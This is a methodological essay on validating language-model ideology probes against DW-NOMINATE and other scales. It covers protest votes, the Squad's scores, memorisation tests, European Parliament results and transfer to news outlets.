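Party leaders reward loyalty, so some members vote for bills they would otherwise oppose. In the example above, a Democrat at 0.1 is slightly closer to the existing law than to the bill and has a 37% chance of voting yea. If her leaders persuade her to vote yea on every such bill, the model will place her to the left of her actual views. Fowler and Lewis (2026), in *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress*, mention a 2001 attempt by McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal to allow for party discipline by giving each party its own cutpoint, the position at which a member is equally likely to vote either way. If party discipline strongly affects votes, DW-NOMINATE partly measures party membership, and a probe can score better by detecting party.

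Leaders also choose what comes to a vote. The Bulwark's *The Mismeasure of Ideology* compares a bill to repeal the income tax with a bill to cut its rate by one percent. If all Republicans vote for the bill and all Democrats vote against it, the effect on DW-NOMINATE scores is the same in both cases, although repeal is far more extreme. Issues that never reach a vote have no effect on the scores. LegBranch's *Left or Right?* (2015) argues that Republican leaders brought partisan bills to a vote more often than Democratic leaders did, and that this partly explains why scores show Republicans moving further from the middle. If so, some of the apparent movement comes from the agenda rather than from changes in members' beliefs.

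The scores also count procedural votes, such as a 2020 House vote on the terms for debating an emergency spending bill and another measure. A member might oppose such terms because she wants to amend the bill or punish her leaders, but the model treats her vote like one on the bill itself. Speaker elections raise the same problem. Fowler and Lewis examined the 15 ballots of the 118th Congress, on which a group of conservative Republicans refused to support Kevin McCarthy. If a researcher codes these ballots as votes for or against McCarthy, the rebels vote with the Democrats and appear more moderate than they are.

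### The Squad

The best-known errors concern the Squad, a group of left-wing House Democrats. Its original members, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Ilhan Omar, Ayanna Pressley and Rashida Tlaib, all entered the House in the 116th Congress, the one that Kim and colleagues used. Jeffrey Lewis, who leads the Voteview project, examined their scores on its website. Lewis (2026), in *Why are Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley, and Tlaib estimated to be moderates*, ranks the 58 first-term House Democrats with a score from most to least liberal. These are some of them:

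| Member | First-dimension score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Sylvia Garcia | −0.771 | 1 |
| Lauren Underwood | −0.594 | 3 |
| Ayanna Pressley | −0.373 | 17 |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | −0.330 | 29 |
| Ilhan Omar | −0.296 | 33 |
| Rashida Tlaib | −0.290 | 34 |
| Jared Golden | −0.105 | 57 |

Omar and Tlaib had earlier ranked among the most liberal newcomers, but their scores moved towards the centre after a few votes on border funding in 2019. Lewis lists 13 votes from the whole Congress on which all four voted nay and the model gave their choice an average probability below 40%. Most concern spending or defence, and one concerns the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

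The most important vote was on emergency border funding. The four were the only Democrats to vote nay, and all but three Republicans did so too. At Underwood's position, the chance of a yea was 100.0% after rounding, so the chance of a nay was at most 0.05%. At the positions the model finally gave the four, the average chance of a nay was 18.9%. The computer maximises the sum of the logarithms of such probabilities, so the move gains at least $\ln(0.189) - \ln(0.0005)$, or about 5.9.

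The move barely worsens the fit on other votes. On a vote where the four sided with their party, it might lower the chance of their actual choice from 99.9% to 99.5%, which reduces the log-likelihood by 0.004. It would take almost 1,500 such votes to cancel the gain from the single vote on border funding, so a few unusual votes can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones.

Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023), in *Ends Against the Middle*, explain that the votes were unusual because both ends of the spectrum voted nay for opposite reasons. In an early 2019 vote to avert a government shutdown, Republicans opposed the bill because it contained no money for a border wall, while left-wing Democrats opposed it because it did not cut funding for detention facilities enough.

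The NOMINATE formula can barely account for this, because a member who is nearer to the yea outcome always has a better than even chance of voting yea. The bell curve flattens at long distances, so two outcomes that are both far away have similar values. If a bill moves policy from 0.6 to 0.2, a member at −0.6 has a 92% chance of voting yea and a member at −1 has an 89% chance, with the same constants as before. That drop is far too small to explain a nay from the far left.

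Duck-Mayr and Montgomery use a different model, in which each bill has an ideal supporter on the line and the chance of a yea can fall on both sides of that point. In effect, the model splits "nay" into "nay from the left" and "nay from the right" and uses a member's other votes to infer which kind she cast. When they fitted it to 846 votes by 438 House members of the 116th Congress, the four members of the Squad came out as the most liberal in the House. On nearly 17% of all roll calls in that House, support did not simply rise or fall from left to right.

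Fowler and Lewis take another approach. They assume that members of the majority party sometimes vote nay in protest against a bill they actually prefer to the existing law. This can happen only when at least 90% of their party votes yea. In that situation

$$\Pr(\text{yea}) = (1-\rho_i)\,\Lambda\big(\beta_j(x_i-\alpha_j)\big)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the member's tendency to protest and $\Lambda$ is the logistic function. The rest is a standard vote model (a close relative of NOMINATE), with $\alpha_j$ as the cutpoint and $\beta_j$ as a measure of how sharply the vote divides left from right.

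Suppose the standard part gives a member a 99% chance of voting yea and her $\rho$ is 5%. Her chance of voting nay is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. If she votes nay, the probability that she was protesting is 0.05/0.0595, or 84%, so the vote gets 16% of the usual weight in the estimate of her position.

In the next Congress, the 117th, the Squad had six members. The standard model ranked them between 56th and 187th most liberal in the House, while the corrected model put them in six of the top seven places. Golden was still the most moderate Democrat under both models. He was the only Democrat to vote against wider background checks for gun buyers, but his other votes suggested that his opposition was sincere.

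Fowler and Lewis built their model in large part because of the Squad's odd scores, so moving the Squad to the far left is weak evidence that the model works in general. Their comparison with scores based on campaign donations, which don't use votes, is a better test. Within the majority party of each House, the new scores agreed with the donation scores more closely than the standard scores did in 20 of 21 Congresses, most of which met before the Squad arrived.

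The two papers disagree about whether protest votes reflect ideology. Fowler and Lewis call them non-ideological, but several of the 13 votes on Lewis's list look like sincere left-wing positions on border enforcement and military spending. That reading is closer to Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's view. It implies that the votes contain good evidence about ideology, but that the standard model counts this evidence toward the wrong side.

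### How well the scores work for everyone else

Poole and Rosenthal considered the possibility that members at both ends of the scale might vote together against the middle. In their 1997 book, they tried models with two cutpoints per vote, but these barely reduced the number of wrongly predicted votes, according to Fowler and Lewis. Recent data support that finding. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery report an average log-likelihood per House vote of −0.11 for the standard model and −0.10 for their own, so both models give a typical recorded vote a probability of about 90%.

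Protest votes are also rare, at fewer than 1 in 500 votes by Fowler and Lewis's estimate. In most Congresses since the late nineteenth century, their corrected scores for the majority party correlate with the standard scores at close to 1. The exceptions include the last three Congresses they studied, the 115th to the 117th. They found that protest votes distort NOMINATE less than the standard model they corrected, because NOMINATE's bell curve can partly account for an extremist voting nay. They describe the consequences for most research as modest.

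Besides predicting roll-call votes, the scores correlate with how members' districts vote in presidential elections, and members with more extreme scores do worse in their own elections. Both relationships are stronger with the corrected scores, which suggests that the standard scores contain information about ideology along with some error. There is little reason to stop using DW-NOMINATE to predict votes or to compare the average Democrat with the average Republican.

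A probe's overall correlation with roll-call scores would hardly show whether it repeats their errors or corrects them. If the four original members of the Squad each belong 150 places further left in the ranking of 552 politicians, and everybody else is in the right order, the Spearman correlation between the wrong ranking and the right one is still about 0.997. Among Democrats alone, it is about 0.97.

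### Other ways to place American politicians

Researchers have built many other scales, which differ mainly in what they observe:

| Scale | What it observes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| DW-NOMINATE | All recorded votes except near-unanimous ones | Party pressure, the agenda, nays from the party's far end |
| Interest-group ratings | Votes that the group selects | The group's own priorities |
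| Donation scores | Who gives money to whom | Donors may have motives other than ideology |
| Activist or expert rankings | Opinions of people who follow politics | Reputation can differ from policy positions |
| Questionnaires | Stated views on policies | Politicians may refuse to answer or answer tactically |
| Text scores | Words in speeches or tweets | Topic, style and party cues |

Interest-group ratings depend on which votes the group chooses to count. Kisaalita (2020) examined ratings by three groups over more than thirty years and found that the groups' choices of votes reflect their own political motives. A probe trained on such a rating would learn the group's view of what counts as liberal or conservative.

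Donation scores exist even for candidates who have never served in Congress. Within a party, however, they agree only weakly with vote-based scores. Fowler and Lewis note that researchers often take this to mean that donation scores are unreliable. But agreement improves after Fowler and Lewis's correction, which suggests that some of the disagreement comes from errors in the vote-based scores.

Questionnaires measure views most directly, but as with the Squad's votes, people can give the same answer for opposite reasons. Someone who disagrees that current enforcement of immigration law is fine may think it too harsh or too lax. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery asked 2,621 people ten questions about immigration and scored the answers with and without allowing for this. Allowing for it raised the correlation between the scores and how people described their own ideology only from 0.618 to 0.627, so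 the problem had little effect on the survey as a whole.

Text-based scores have worked better for Democrats than for Republicans. O'Hagan and Schein had GPT-3.5 rate senators directly and then rate their tweets. The two sets of ratings agreed closely for Democrats, but for Republicans they did so only after O'Hagan and Schein told the model to write out its reasoning before giving a number. They mention that an earlier method based on word counts also worked better for Democrats. A text-based scale could therefore make a probe look worse on Republicans even if the activations contained equally good information about both parties.

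Rankings by activists capture what engaged people mean when they call someone liberal or conservative. But activists can be wrong about policy, and among Republicans their judgements may partly reflect loyalty to Donald Trump. None of these scales measures ideology without error, but their errors have different causes, so the scales are useful together.

### What a match with the scale means

If DW-NOMINATE contains errors, a probe can match it too closely. With three scales whose errors are unrelated, a researcher can estimate how close the match ought to be. Let $r_{vd}$, $r_{va}$ and $r_{da}$ be the correlations within one party between votes and donations, votes and activist rankings, and donations and activist rankings. If all three scales measure the same underlying ideology, the correlation between the vote-based score and that ideology is

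$$\sqrt{\frac{r_{vd}\, r_{va}}{r_{da}}}$$

For instance, correlations of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 would give 0.69, so a probe that recovered ideology perfectly would correlate at only 0.69 with DW-NOMINATE within the party. A probe that reached 0.9 would have to be using something specific to votes, such as how often a member casts protest votes.

By the same reasoning, a low correlation with the scale can understate a probe's correlation with ideology. The best head for Llama 2 has an implied within-party correlation with DW-NOMINATE of about 0.42. If the ceiling were 0.69 and the probe's errors were unrelated to the scale's, the probe's correlation with ideology would be 0.42/0.69, or about 0.61. The ceiling and the resulting 0.61 are hypothetical, and the errors of real scales are probably related, since activists read about how senators vote. But we need some estimate of this kind to judge whether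 0.42 is poor or respectable.

Omar's case shows how hard it is to interpret a single prediction. Kim and colleagues label her and eight other politicians in their plot of predicted against actual scores for Llama 2, but they give no number for her and don't comment on her position. A prediction near her Voteview score of −0.296 would look accurate, but the probe might have learned her voting record or only recognised her as a Democrat. The average House Democrat scored about −0.38 in 2021–22. A prediction of −0.6 would count as an error of 0.3, though it would be closer to her reputation. Neither a party label nor a memorised score would explain it, but it could still be an ordinary mistake.

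Researchers need more members and a second scale to tell these apart. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery give a short list of members whose positions depend most on the choice of model. Besides the Squad, it includes the Democrats Pramila Jayapal, Peter DeFazio and Ro Khanna, and the Republicans Thomas Massie and Chip Roy. If a probe places most of these members further from the centre than the standard model does, its disagreements with the vote-based scores probably aren't random.

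A tempting test with all members is to check whether the probe's errors go in the same direction as the differences between the second scale and DW-NOMINATE. This test is biased. Both quantities subtract the same DW-NOMINATE score, so they will be correlated even if the probe gives every Democrat the same value. A regression within each party avoids the problem:

$$\hat{y}_i = a + b\,y_i + c\,z_i + \text{error}$$

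where $\hat{y}_i$ is the probe's prediction, $y_i$ is the DW-NOMINATE score and $z_i$ is the score on the second scale. If $c$ is clearly positive, the probe contains information from the second scale that DW-NOMINATE lacks. For a probe that detects only party, both $b$ and $c$ would be about zero. With a corrected vote score as $z$, a positive $c$ would suggest that the probe makes up for some of the errors in its own training target.

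### Published scores in the training data

A language model may also have been trained on the scores themselves, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. *Realtime NOMINATE Ideology and Related Data* (Lewis, Poole and colleagues, 2026) offers them as a free download, and news stories and encyclopedia articles repeat many of them. O'Hagan and Schein list this kind of contamination among the reasons to distrust scores from a language model.

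A model trained on text that contains these scores may not have stored them in a usable form. A model with 7 billion parameters is unlikely to have memorised three decimal places for every obscure member of the House. The lawmaker probes are also too inaccurate to be recovering exact scores for everyone, although the models may have memorised the scores of famous members or a rough ranking. Shuffling the scores doesn't test for memorisation, because shuffled scores are unrelated to memorised scores as well as to ideology.

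Voteview updates its scores as members cast new votes, which allows a possible test for memorisation. The Squad's scores, for example, changed noticeably during 2019. If a probe's predictions fit an older copy of the scores better than the current one, the model may have memorised the older copy. However, news coverage from that time could produce the same result, because it describes how members had voted up to then.

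Newly elected members provide a cleaner test. The 118th Congress first met in January 2023, after Llama 2's main training data ended in September 2022. Members who first entered Congress that January had no earlier DW-NOMINATE scores, but many had already campaigned, given interviews or sat in a state legislature. A researcher could train the probe on the 116th Congress and apply it to these newcomers. If it ranked them correctly within each party, memorized scores for them could not explain the result. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model may have learned very little about them.

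The corrected scores allow the same kind of test for well-known members. Fowler and Lewis published their paper in February 2026, more than three years after Llama 2's main training data ended. If a probe trained on DW-NOMINATE predicted the corrected scores of House Democrats better than it predicted their DW-NOMINATE scores, memorised DW-NOMINATE scores could not explain the result. The model would have to be using something else it had learned about these politicians, such as their speeches, policy positions or how journalists describe them.

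## Left and right outside the United States

Political scientists have applied NOMINATE and similar methods to many parliaments outside the United States, but the line on which these methods place members there often doesn't run from left to right.

### Government against opposition

In a parliamentary system, the government usually needs majority support to stay in office, so its members have a strong reason to vote for its bills. Opposition members want to replace the government, so they have a reason to vote against those bills, even ones they prefer to the existing law. Dewan and Spirling call this pattern a central regularity of systems with Westminster-style features, where about 40% of people in democracies live.

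In *UK OC OK?*, Spirling and McLean (2007) applied Optimal Classification to votes in the modern House of Commons. This method, a relative of NOMINATE, looks for the ordering of members that fits the most votes. The resulting rank orders were misleading. Using simulations and qualitative evidence, they traced the problem to government-versus-opposition politics and the strategic voting that comes with it.

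Suppose Labour governs with 60% of the seats, and the leftmost tenth of its members often vote against its bills for being too timid. The Conservatives vote against the same bills for being too radical. The rebels share more votes with the Conservatives than loyal Labour members do, so the method puts them at Labour's right-hand edge. If it orders everyone else correctly, the rank correlation between estimated and true positions is 0.46 within Labour but 0.88 across the whole House.

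The Squad's scores in Congress have the same kind of error, but protest votes are rare there. British parties vote so cohesively that rebellions provide much of the evidence for ordering members within a party.

Hix and Noury (2016), in *Government-opposition or left-right?*, investigated how common this is. They used recorded votes to estimate a map of each of 16 legislatures, then analysed vote by vote how much of the map came from government-opposition dynamics and how much from parties' left-right positions. Government-opposition interests were the main driver of voting in most institutional settings, and they conclude that voting in most legislatures is "more like Westminster than Washington, DC". Coalitions formed issue by issue along a single policy dimension only in presidential systems with coalition governments and in parliamentary systems with minority governments.

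In a two-party system, a government-opposition scale and a left-right scale are hard to tell apart because both put the parties at opposite ends. The two scales differ when a centrist coalition governs against opponents on both sides. The radical left and the radical right then vote nay together, and a one-dimensional scale may place them next to each other.

### A second axis and another meaning of "liberal"

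Many party systems take more than one dimension to describe. In the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, political scientists rate European parties on axes that include economic left-right and GAL-TAN, a cultural axis that runs from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. Attitudes to European integration form another axis, and far-left and far-right parties can be on the same side of it.

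In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had language models vote on real motions and placed the models on the two Chapel Hill axes alongside the parties. On Dutch motions, the models scored about 4 to 6 on the economic axis, in the same range as the country's progressive parties. On the cultural axis they scored about 5 to 6, well above those parties' scores of 1 to 2. A single left-right score would not show this difference. The cultural scores may partly reflect noise, because a model that voted at random would also land near the middle of both axes.

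In Japan, a politician's position on one issue predicts their positions on others less well than it does in Congress. According to Kato and colleagues, a politician's opposition to recognising the Self-Defence Forces in the constitution does not always predict their views on other topics. They therefore measured defence and nuclear power separately. Because Japan records individual votes on only some bills, they used speeches by members of the lower house. For each topic, they drew a line between the text embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a text) of two opposing positions and located each politician along it.

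The American labels also mean different things in other countries. An American liberal is on the left, but in much of Europe a liberal party favours free markets and may be in the centre or on the right. The Netherlands has two large liberal parties, D66 and the VVD. Chen and colleagues place D66 in the progressive bloc and the VVD among the right-conservative parties, although both have belonged to the same liberal group in the European Parliament. If a probe's direction partly reflects what "liberal" means in American text, the probe should place VVD politicians too far to the left.

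### Probes on the European Parliament

Nourji's thesis appears to be the first to train ideology probes on individual politicians outside the United States. The probes' target is a scale from Simon Hix, Abdul Noury and Gérard Roland, who applied the NOMINATE method to recorded votes in the European Parliament. Its first dimension captures left and right, and its second captures support for European integration. The European Parliament suits such a scale fairly well because it has no government and opposition in the national sense.

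Nourji used the scores of 695 members (MEPs) from 15 countries who served between July 1999 and May 2004. The prompt was the English one from the lawmaker experiment, with "the European Parliament" in place of "the United States" and 1999 as the year. The probes and models were the same as in Nourji's American tests:

| | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best head, US Congresses of 1999–2005 | 0.828–0.839 | 0.866–0.874 | 0.798–0.813 |
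| Best head, European Parliament of 1999–2004 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |
| Training score minus test score, 116th Congress | 0.023 | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| Training score minus test score, European Parliament | 0.133 | 0.075 | 0.169 |

The European scores are well above chance. With 695 members, the best of about 1,000 heads would score roughly 0.12 on pure noise. But in each model the European scores are lower than even the name-only result for American politicians, which came from a prompt that only asked the model to spell a name backwards.

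The gap between training and test scores is also larger for the European Parliament, although its probes had more training examples (about 347 members, compared with 276). More of what these probes learned must have been specific to the members in the training half.

### What knowing the political group would achieve

MEPs sit in political groups, such as the Socialists or the Greens, that combine parties from several countries. The party-only calculation for Congress extends to any number of groups if their scores do not overlap. Let group $i$ have a share $p_i$ of the members. As with two parties, the differences in rank among its own members contribute $p_i^3/12$ to the total variance of 1/12. A probe that gets the order of the groups right but orders the members of each group at random captures everything except these within-group parts, so its correlation is

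$$\rho = 1 - \sum_i p_i^3$$

For two groups this equals $3pq$, as before. For groups of equal size, it is 0.75 with two groups, 0.89 with three and 0.96 with five. The European Parliament of 1999 to 2004 had two large groups and several small ones. If the large ones had 35% and 30% of members and five others had 7% each, the correlation would be 0.93. All three European results are far below 0.93, so they are no evidence that the probes detected anything beyond group membership.

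The groups may overlap, however, because each contains parties from many countries. A British Conservative can vote quite differently from a German Christian Democrat in the same group. If the groups overlap, the benchmark is the share of the variance in ranks that lies between them. It would fall to 0.667, the best European result, if a third of the variance lay within groups, and to 0.415 if 58% did. In the example without overlap, only 7% of the variance lies within groups.

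Nourji plots the scores by group but doesn't report the groups' sizes or the extent of the overlap, so the actual benchmark is unknown. Applying the within-party shuffle to the political groups would provide an estimate.

Nationality is another possible cue. A name like Giuseppe or Søren suggests a country, and some countries sent delegations further to the right than others. If differences between countries accounted for 10% of the variance in ranks, knowing the country alone would give a correlation of about 0.32, a large part of the 0.415 for Llama 2. Nourji lists controlling for country among the tests still to be done.

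### Why the European scores are lower

The age of the data can't be the main reason, because the same models do well on Congresses from the same years. The number of parties can't be the whole reason either. Of the 695 MEPs, 57.1% have scores on the right half of the scale. A probe that captured only which half each member belonged to, and nothing about groups, would reach 3 × 0.571 × 0.429, or 0.73. All three models score lower. If their probes capture no other information, the Llama 2 probe must put about 22% of members in the wrong half, the Qwen probe 19% and the Llama 3.1 probe 5%.

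A shortage of text about individual MEPs is a more likely explanation. Suppose a probe works as well for MEPs who are adequately covered in its model's training data as it does for members of Congress, and gives the other MEPs scores unrelated to their votes. The results would then imply that the training data adequately covers about half of the MEPs for Llama 2, 57% for Qwen and 77% for Llama 3.1. These shares are plausible for politicians who receive little coverage even at home. A researcher could test this by prompting each model for every MEP's country and group, then calculating the correlation only among MEPs for whom both answers are correct. If the shortage of text is the cause, this correlation should be close to the one for members of Congress.

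Much of the text about MEPs is also in languages other than English. Llama 3.1 had broader multilingual training than Llama 2 and does much better, which fits this explanation. But Qwen 2.5 also had broad multilingual training, as Nourji points out, and it barely beats Llama 2. Comparing British and Irish members with the rest and repeating the prompt in each member's own language would help test the explanation.

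Research on prompts in different languages gives mixed evidence about whether models use the same representation of politics in each language. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) compared answers in 14 languages from models playing political personas. It found that changing the language often moved the answers by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on a political compass but usually left the personas in the same order, which it interprets as a sign that the models apply a broadly shared representation. However, each prompt assigned a persona, such as a left-wing libertarian, so a model could keep the order by following that instruction in each language separately.

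Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bias Beyond Borders* that political directions from different languages are not directly comparable. In Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B, they rotate each language's activations to match the English ones before using a common direction. Rotation can align any two directions, so a good match afterwards would not show that the languages shared a direction beforehand.

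Nourji also suggests that left and right in the European Parliament may fit the American liberal-conservative axis poorly. Because Nourji trained the European probes on European scores, a poor fit would matter only if the models had learned the American axis and had no comparable direction for Europe. Probes for the second dimension, support for integration, could help test this explanation. If they did much better than the left-right probes, the models would contain a fair amount of information about MEPs but organise it differently. If they did equally badly, the models would be more likely to lack information about MEPs in general.

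### Similar heads, possibly different directions

Nourji also ranked all the heads in each model by how well they predict the scores, once for the 116th Congress and once for the European Parliament. The two rankings correlated at 0.85 for Llama 2, 0.92 for Llama 3.1 and 0.88 for Qwen. Rankings from the name-only control correlated with the political ones at only 0.48 to 0.62. Nourji concludes that the models have a "partially shared activation-level structure" for American and European ideology, but leaves open whether that structure plays a causal role.

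The same heads can best predict ideology for both Americans and Europeans even if the probes' directions differ. Suppose every head produces two numbers for each politician. For Americans, the first number tracks ideology and the second is noise, and for Europeans it is the other way round. The American probe then has weights (1, 0) and the European probe (0, 1). If the same heads are less noisy in both settings, the two rankings of heads could agree perfectly. But the two directions are at right angles, so the American probe could not predict Europeans' ideology.

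Part of the agreement could arise because the best heads in both settings are mostly in the middle layers. If the same half of the heads were more informative in both settings, but the order within each half were unrelated, the rankings would still correlate at 0.75. With that split, correlations of 0.85 to 0.92 would imply an average correlation of 0.40 to 0.68 within the halves, which is still substantial. Comparing heads only with others in the same layer would remove the effect of differences between layers.

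The comparison with the name-only control is also hard to interpret, because that control used only American names. The American political prompts share a task with the European political prompts, but they share people with the name-only prompts. The figures therefore suggest that the task affects which heads do well more than the parliament does. When a model is about to write a quotation, certain heads may bring many kinds of facts about the speaker to the last token, including nationality and gender.

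Probes for gender or age would test whether the shared heads are specific to ideology. If the head rankings from those probes also correlated with the ideology ranking at around 0.85, the shared heads would have little to do with ideology in particular. Nourji's shuffled labels, which gave correlations below 0.25 between rankings, can't rule out that possibility.

Researchers can test for a shared direction more directly by applying the American probe to the MEPs without retraining it. Only the ranking of the predictions should count, because different prompt wording may shift all the scores by a constant. Researchers can also measure the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights. For random directions in 128 dimensions, this cosine varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so a value of 0.5 would be strong evidence of overlap. A value near zero would be less conclusive,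 since ridge regression can produce quite different weights for similar predictions when the inputs are correlated.

### Expert surveys, manifestos and questionnaires

Expert surveys avoid the problem of strategic voting because they ask about a party's position directly. In *Affective Polarization Amongst Swedish Politicians*, t'Serstevens, Cerina and Peper (2025) tested whether politicians far from the centre post more attacks on other parties. They measured ideology with DW-NOMINATE, run on ten years of votes in the Swedish parliament, and also with Chapel Hill expert scores and ratings from GPT-4o. The probability of such an effect was 97% with the Chapel Hill scores and 94% to 96% with GPT-4o's ratings, but only 39% with the vote-based scores. They conclude that DW-NOMINATE "did not perform well" in Sweden, probably because its assumptions do not suit a fluid multiparty system.

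This evidence is indirect, because a scale can fail to predict attacks on Twitter and still measure ideology, and t'Serstevens and colleagues give no correlations between the scales themselves. Their sample also includes 17 politicians who had no votes to analyse. The result is still surprising, because Sweden had minority governments throughout that decade, and minority government is one of the settings where Hix and Noury found left-right voting.

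The parliamentary benchmark by Chen and colleagues suggests that votes in multiparty systems contain left-right information. It covers 2,701 Dutch motions with votes from 15 parties, 10,584 Norwegian motions with 9 parties and 2,480 Spanish initiatives with 10. They trained a regression to predict each party's Chapel Hill scores on two axes from its votes, and tested it on one left-out party at a time. The regression recovered between 81% and 97% of the variance in the scores.

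The Swedish and benchmark results can both be right. NOMINATE fits the dimension that best explains all the votes, which may separate government from opposition. The regression finds the combination of votes that best predicts the experts' ratings, even if that combination explains only a small part of the voting. The benchmark's percentages are also uncertain. For nine parties, a correlation of 0.9 (81% of the variance) has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.59 to 0.98.

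Party-level scores have a serious drawback as targets for probes, because every member of a party gets the same score. A probe could predict the scores perfectly by learning one score per party and identifying each politician's party. Testing on politicians from parties in the training data therefore can't show whether the probe detects ideology or only party. The researcher has to leave whole parties out of training, which makes the effective number of examples the number of parties rather than the number of politicians.

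Data from several countries and elections would help test ideology probes outside the United States. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) replicates seven political science studies. In one of them, Di Leo and colleagues gave a language model only the names of two European parties and asked which is further right. The data cover European Parliament elections from 1979 to 2019 and provide three benchmarks: manifestos, expert surveys and voters' own placements of the parties. The expert survey values for 1988 and 1992 are interpolated.

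*How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026) used a panel of language models to score manifestos for the 2024 European elections on the environment, sentence by sentence. The scores ranked the parties in close to the same order as the Chapel Hill expert ratings, but were systematically greener. The paper attributes this gap to the difference between the promises in manifestos and parties' governing records. Ranking parties by either source would give a probe similar targets, but mixing manifesto scores for some parties with expert scores for others would add a false difference between the two groups.

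For individual politicians, questionnaires are a good alternative where enough candidates answer them. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) analysed answers by Swiss politicians on Smartvote, a website that matches voters with candidates. The order of the parties on the main dimension in these answers had a correlation of 0.943 with their left-right order, ignoring the sign. With six parties, this means two neighbouring parties are swapped.

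Britain also has a survey-based ranking of individual members of parliament, which avoids the problems with votes in the Commons. But according to PoliticsHome, respondents seem to assume that ethnic minority members are further left than they are. A probe that used names to place these members too far left would score better against the ranking because of that error.

### Party probes in six countries

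Other recent probing work outside the United States mostly predicts parties rather than positions on a scale. *Reading Between the Tokens* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on seven models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, covering parties in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Each probe predicts whether a text belongs to one particular party. The training texts came from voting-advice websites, which list parties' positions on policy questions with explanations.

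The probes reached F1 scores above 96% on held-out texts, compared with about 33% for probes trained on shuffled labels. This shows that probes can decode party in several countries and languages when the input describes policies, so the weak results for MEPs do not necessarily mean that these models encode little information about European politics. But the probes may rely partly on wording, which the comparison with shuffled labels would not detect. The German explanations come from the parties themselves, and a party may use the same phrases in many answers.

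Separate probes for each party also don't show whether the model arranges the parties from left to right. A probe for the German Greens and another for the Christian Democrats could both be perfectly accurate even if the model had no common axis for the two parties. Ball and colleagues' probes could help test for such an axis. If parties with similar Chapel Hill scores have similar probe directions, and the similarity falls steadily as the scores move apart, the model probably arranges parties by ideology to some extent. The comparison would have to use explanations with party names and stock phrases removed, because allied parties often share slogans as well as policies.

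## Transfer to other speakers, texts and topics

If a probe measures ideology, it ought to keep working on speakers, texts and topics that were missing from its training data.

### Agreement and distinctness

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced convergent and discriminant validity in 1959. They proposed that a measure should agree with measures of the same trait that use different methods, and agree less with measures of other traits. In their comparison, if one method gives more similar results for two different traits than two methods give for the same trait, the results probably reflect the method more than the trait.

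The scales Wu and colleagues built from ChatGPT's answers show how demanding this comparison is. Among Republican senators, ChatGPT's ideology scale correlated at 0.649 with DW-NOMINATE, which measures the same trait by a different method. It correlated more strongly, at 0.684 ignoring the sign, with ChatGPT's own gun control scale, which measures a different trait by the same method, so it narrowly fails among Republicans. Among Democrats it passes easily, with 0.838 against 0.570. Views on guns are part of ideology, so some correlation between the two ChatGPT scales is legitimate.

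Testing a probe on held-out lawmakers does not show whether its results agree with those of a second method, because the prompt and target scale are the same as in training. It also does not show whether the probe distinguishes ideology from party, region and fame, because these correlate with ideology in the same way in both halves of Congress. Testing more lawmakers would make the score more precise but would not solve either problem.

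### From lawmakers to news outlets

Kim and colleagues also applied their probes to 400 news outlets without retraining them. They prompted each model for a statement from a news source in the United States and started the answer with the outlet's name and "reported that". They then averaged the predictions of the 32 heads that had worked best for lawmakers and compared them with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company that places outlets on a left-to-right scale. The Spearman correlations were 0.798 for Llama, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna, although an appendix gives 0.765 for Llama. The heads were chosen on lawmakers, so the selection did not inflate these correlations.

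Ad Fontes has at least three analysts, including one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning, rate each article at the same time. It then combines the article scores into a score for the outlet. The target therefore depends on how people perceive articles rather than on votes. News outlets have no DW-NOMINATE scores, so memorised scores can't directly explain the result. This is the best evidence so far that the probes detect more than facts about members of Congress.

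Transfer to news outlets is weaker evidence that the probes found ideology, because the prompt contains only the outlet's name and none of its articles. The model's training data probably includes many descriptions of Fox News as conservative, and may include the Ad Fontes ratings. A name can also reveal an outlet's politics, as with *The American Conservative*. A probe for party would probably do well too, since text about Fox News often mentions Republicans.

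A probe that sorted the outlets perfectly into a left half and a right half, but ordered each half at random, would score 0.75. With 400 outlets, the standard error at that level is about 0.02, so only Llama's 0.798 is noticeably higher. A probe that distinguished three equally common reputations (left, centre and right) could score 0.89. All the models score well below that, so an outlet's rough reputation could explain the results.

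A stricter test would use the articles themselves, after removing the outlet's name, the bylines and any stock phrases that identify the outlet. If the probe's average score for an outlet's articles still matched the ratings, the outlet's reputation would be much less likely to explain the match.

The same appendix reports a test of the Llama probes on 411 political parties around the world. The prompts name a party and its country, and the target is the left-right score from the Manifesto Project, a research database on parties. The overall correlation was 0.531. It was 0.920 in New Zealand, 0.916 in Australia, 0.883 in Canada and 0.845 in the United Kingdom, but weak or negative in some other countries. Each country's figure probably rests on only a few parties.

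Australia's Liberal Party is on the centre-right, so the correlation of 0.916 there leaves little room for errors caused by the American meaning of "liberal". The result also counts against the idea that the probe detects only American party membership, since none of these parties is Democratic or Republican. But the probe may still be detecting party if the model associates foreign conservatives with Republicans. That would also fit the high scores in English-speaking countries, which probably have the most coverage in the model's training data.

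### Colouring essays word by word

Kim and colleagues ran the probes over the models' essays and coloured each word blue (liberal) or red (conservative) according to the probe's reading of one attention head in Mistral. A passage in which supporters of immigration argue for its benefits came out blue, and one that describes abortion as the termination of a human life came out red. They judged these colours by eye and did not score them.

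The colours are hard to interpret because the essays report both sides. When the model writes that opponents of abortion want to make it illegal, it describes a conservative view without adopting it. A probe may respond to the view under discussion, to a term like "pro-life" or to the model's own stance. Testing the probe on sentences that mention a view to reject it would help distinguish these possibilities.

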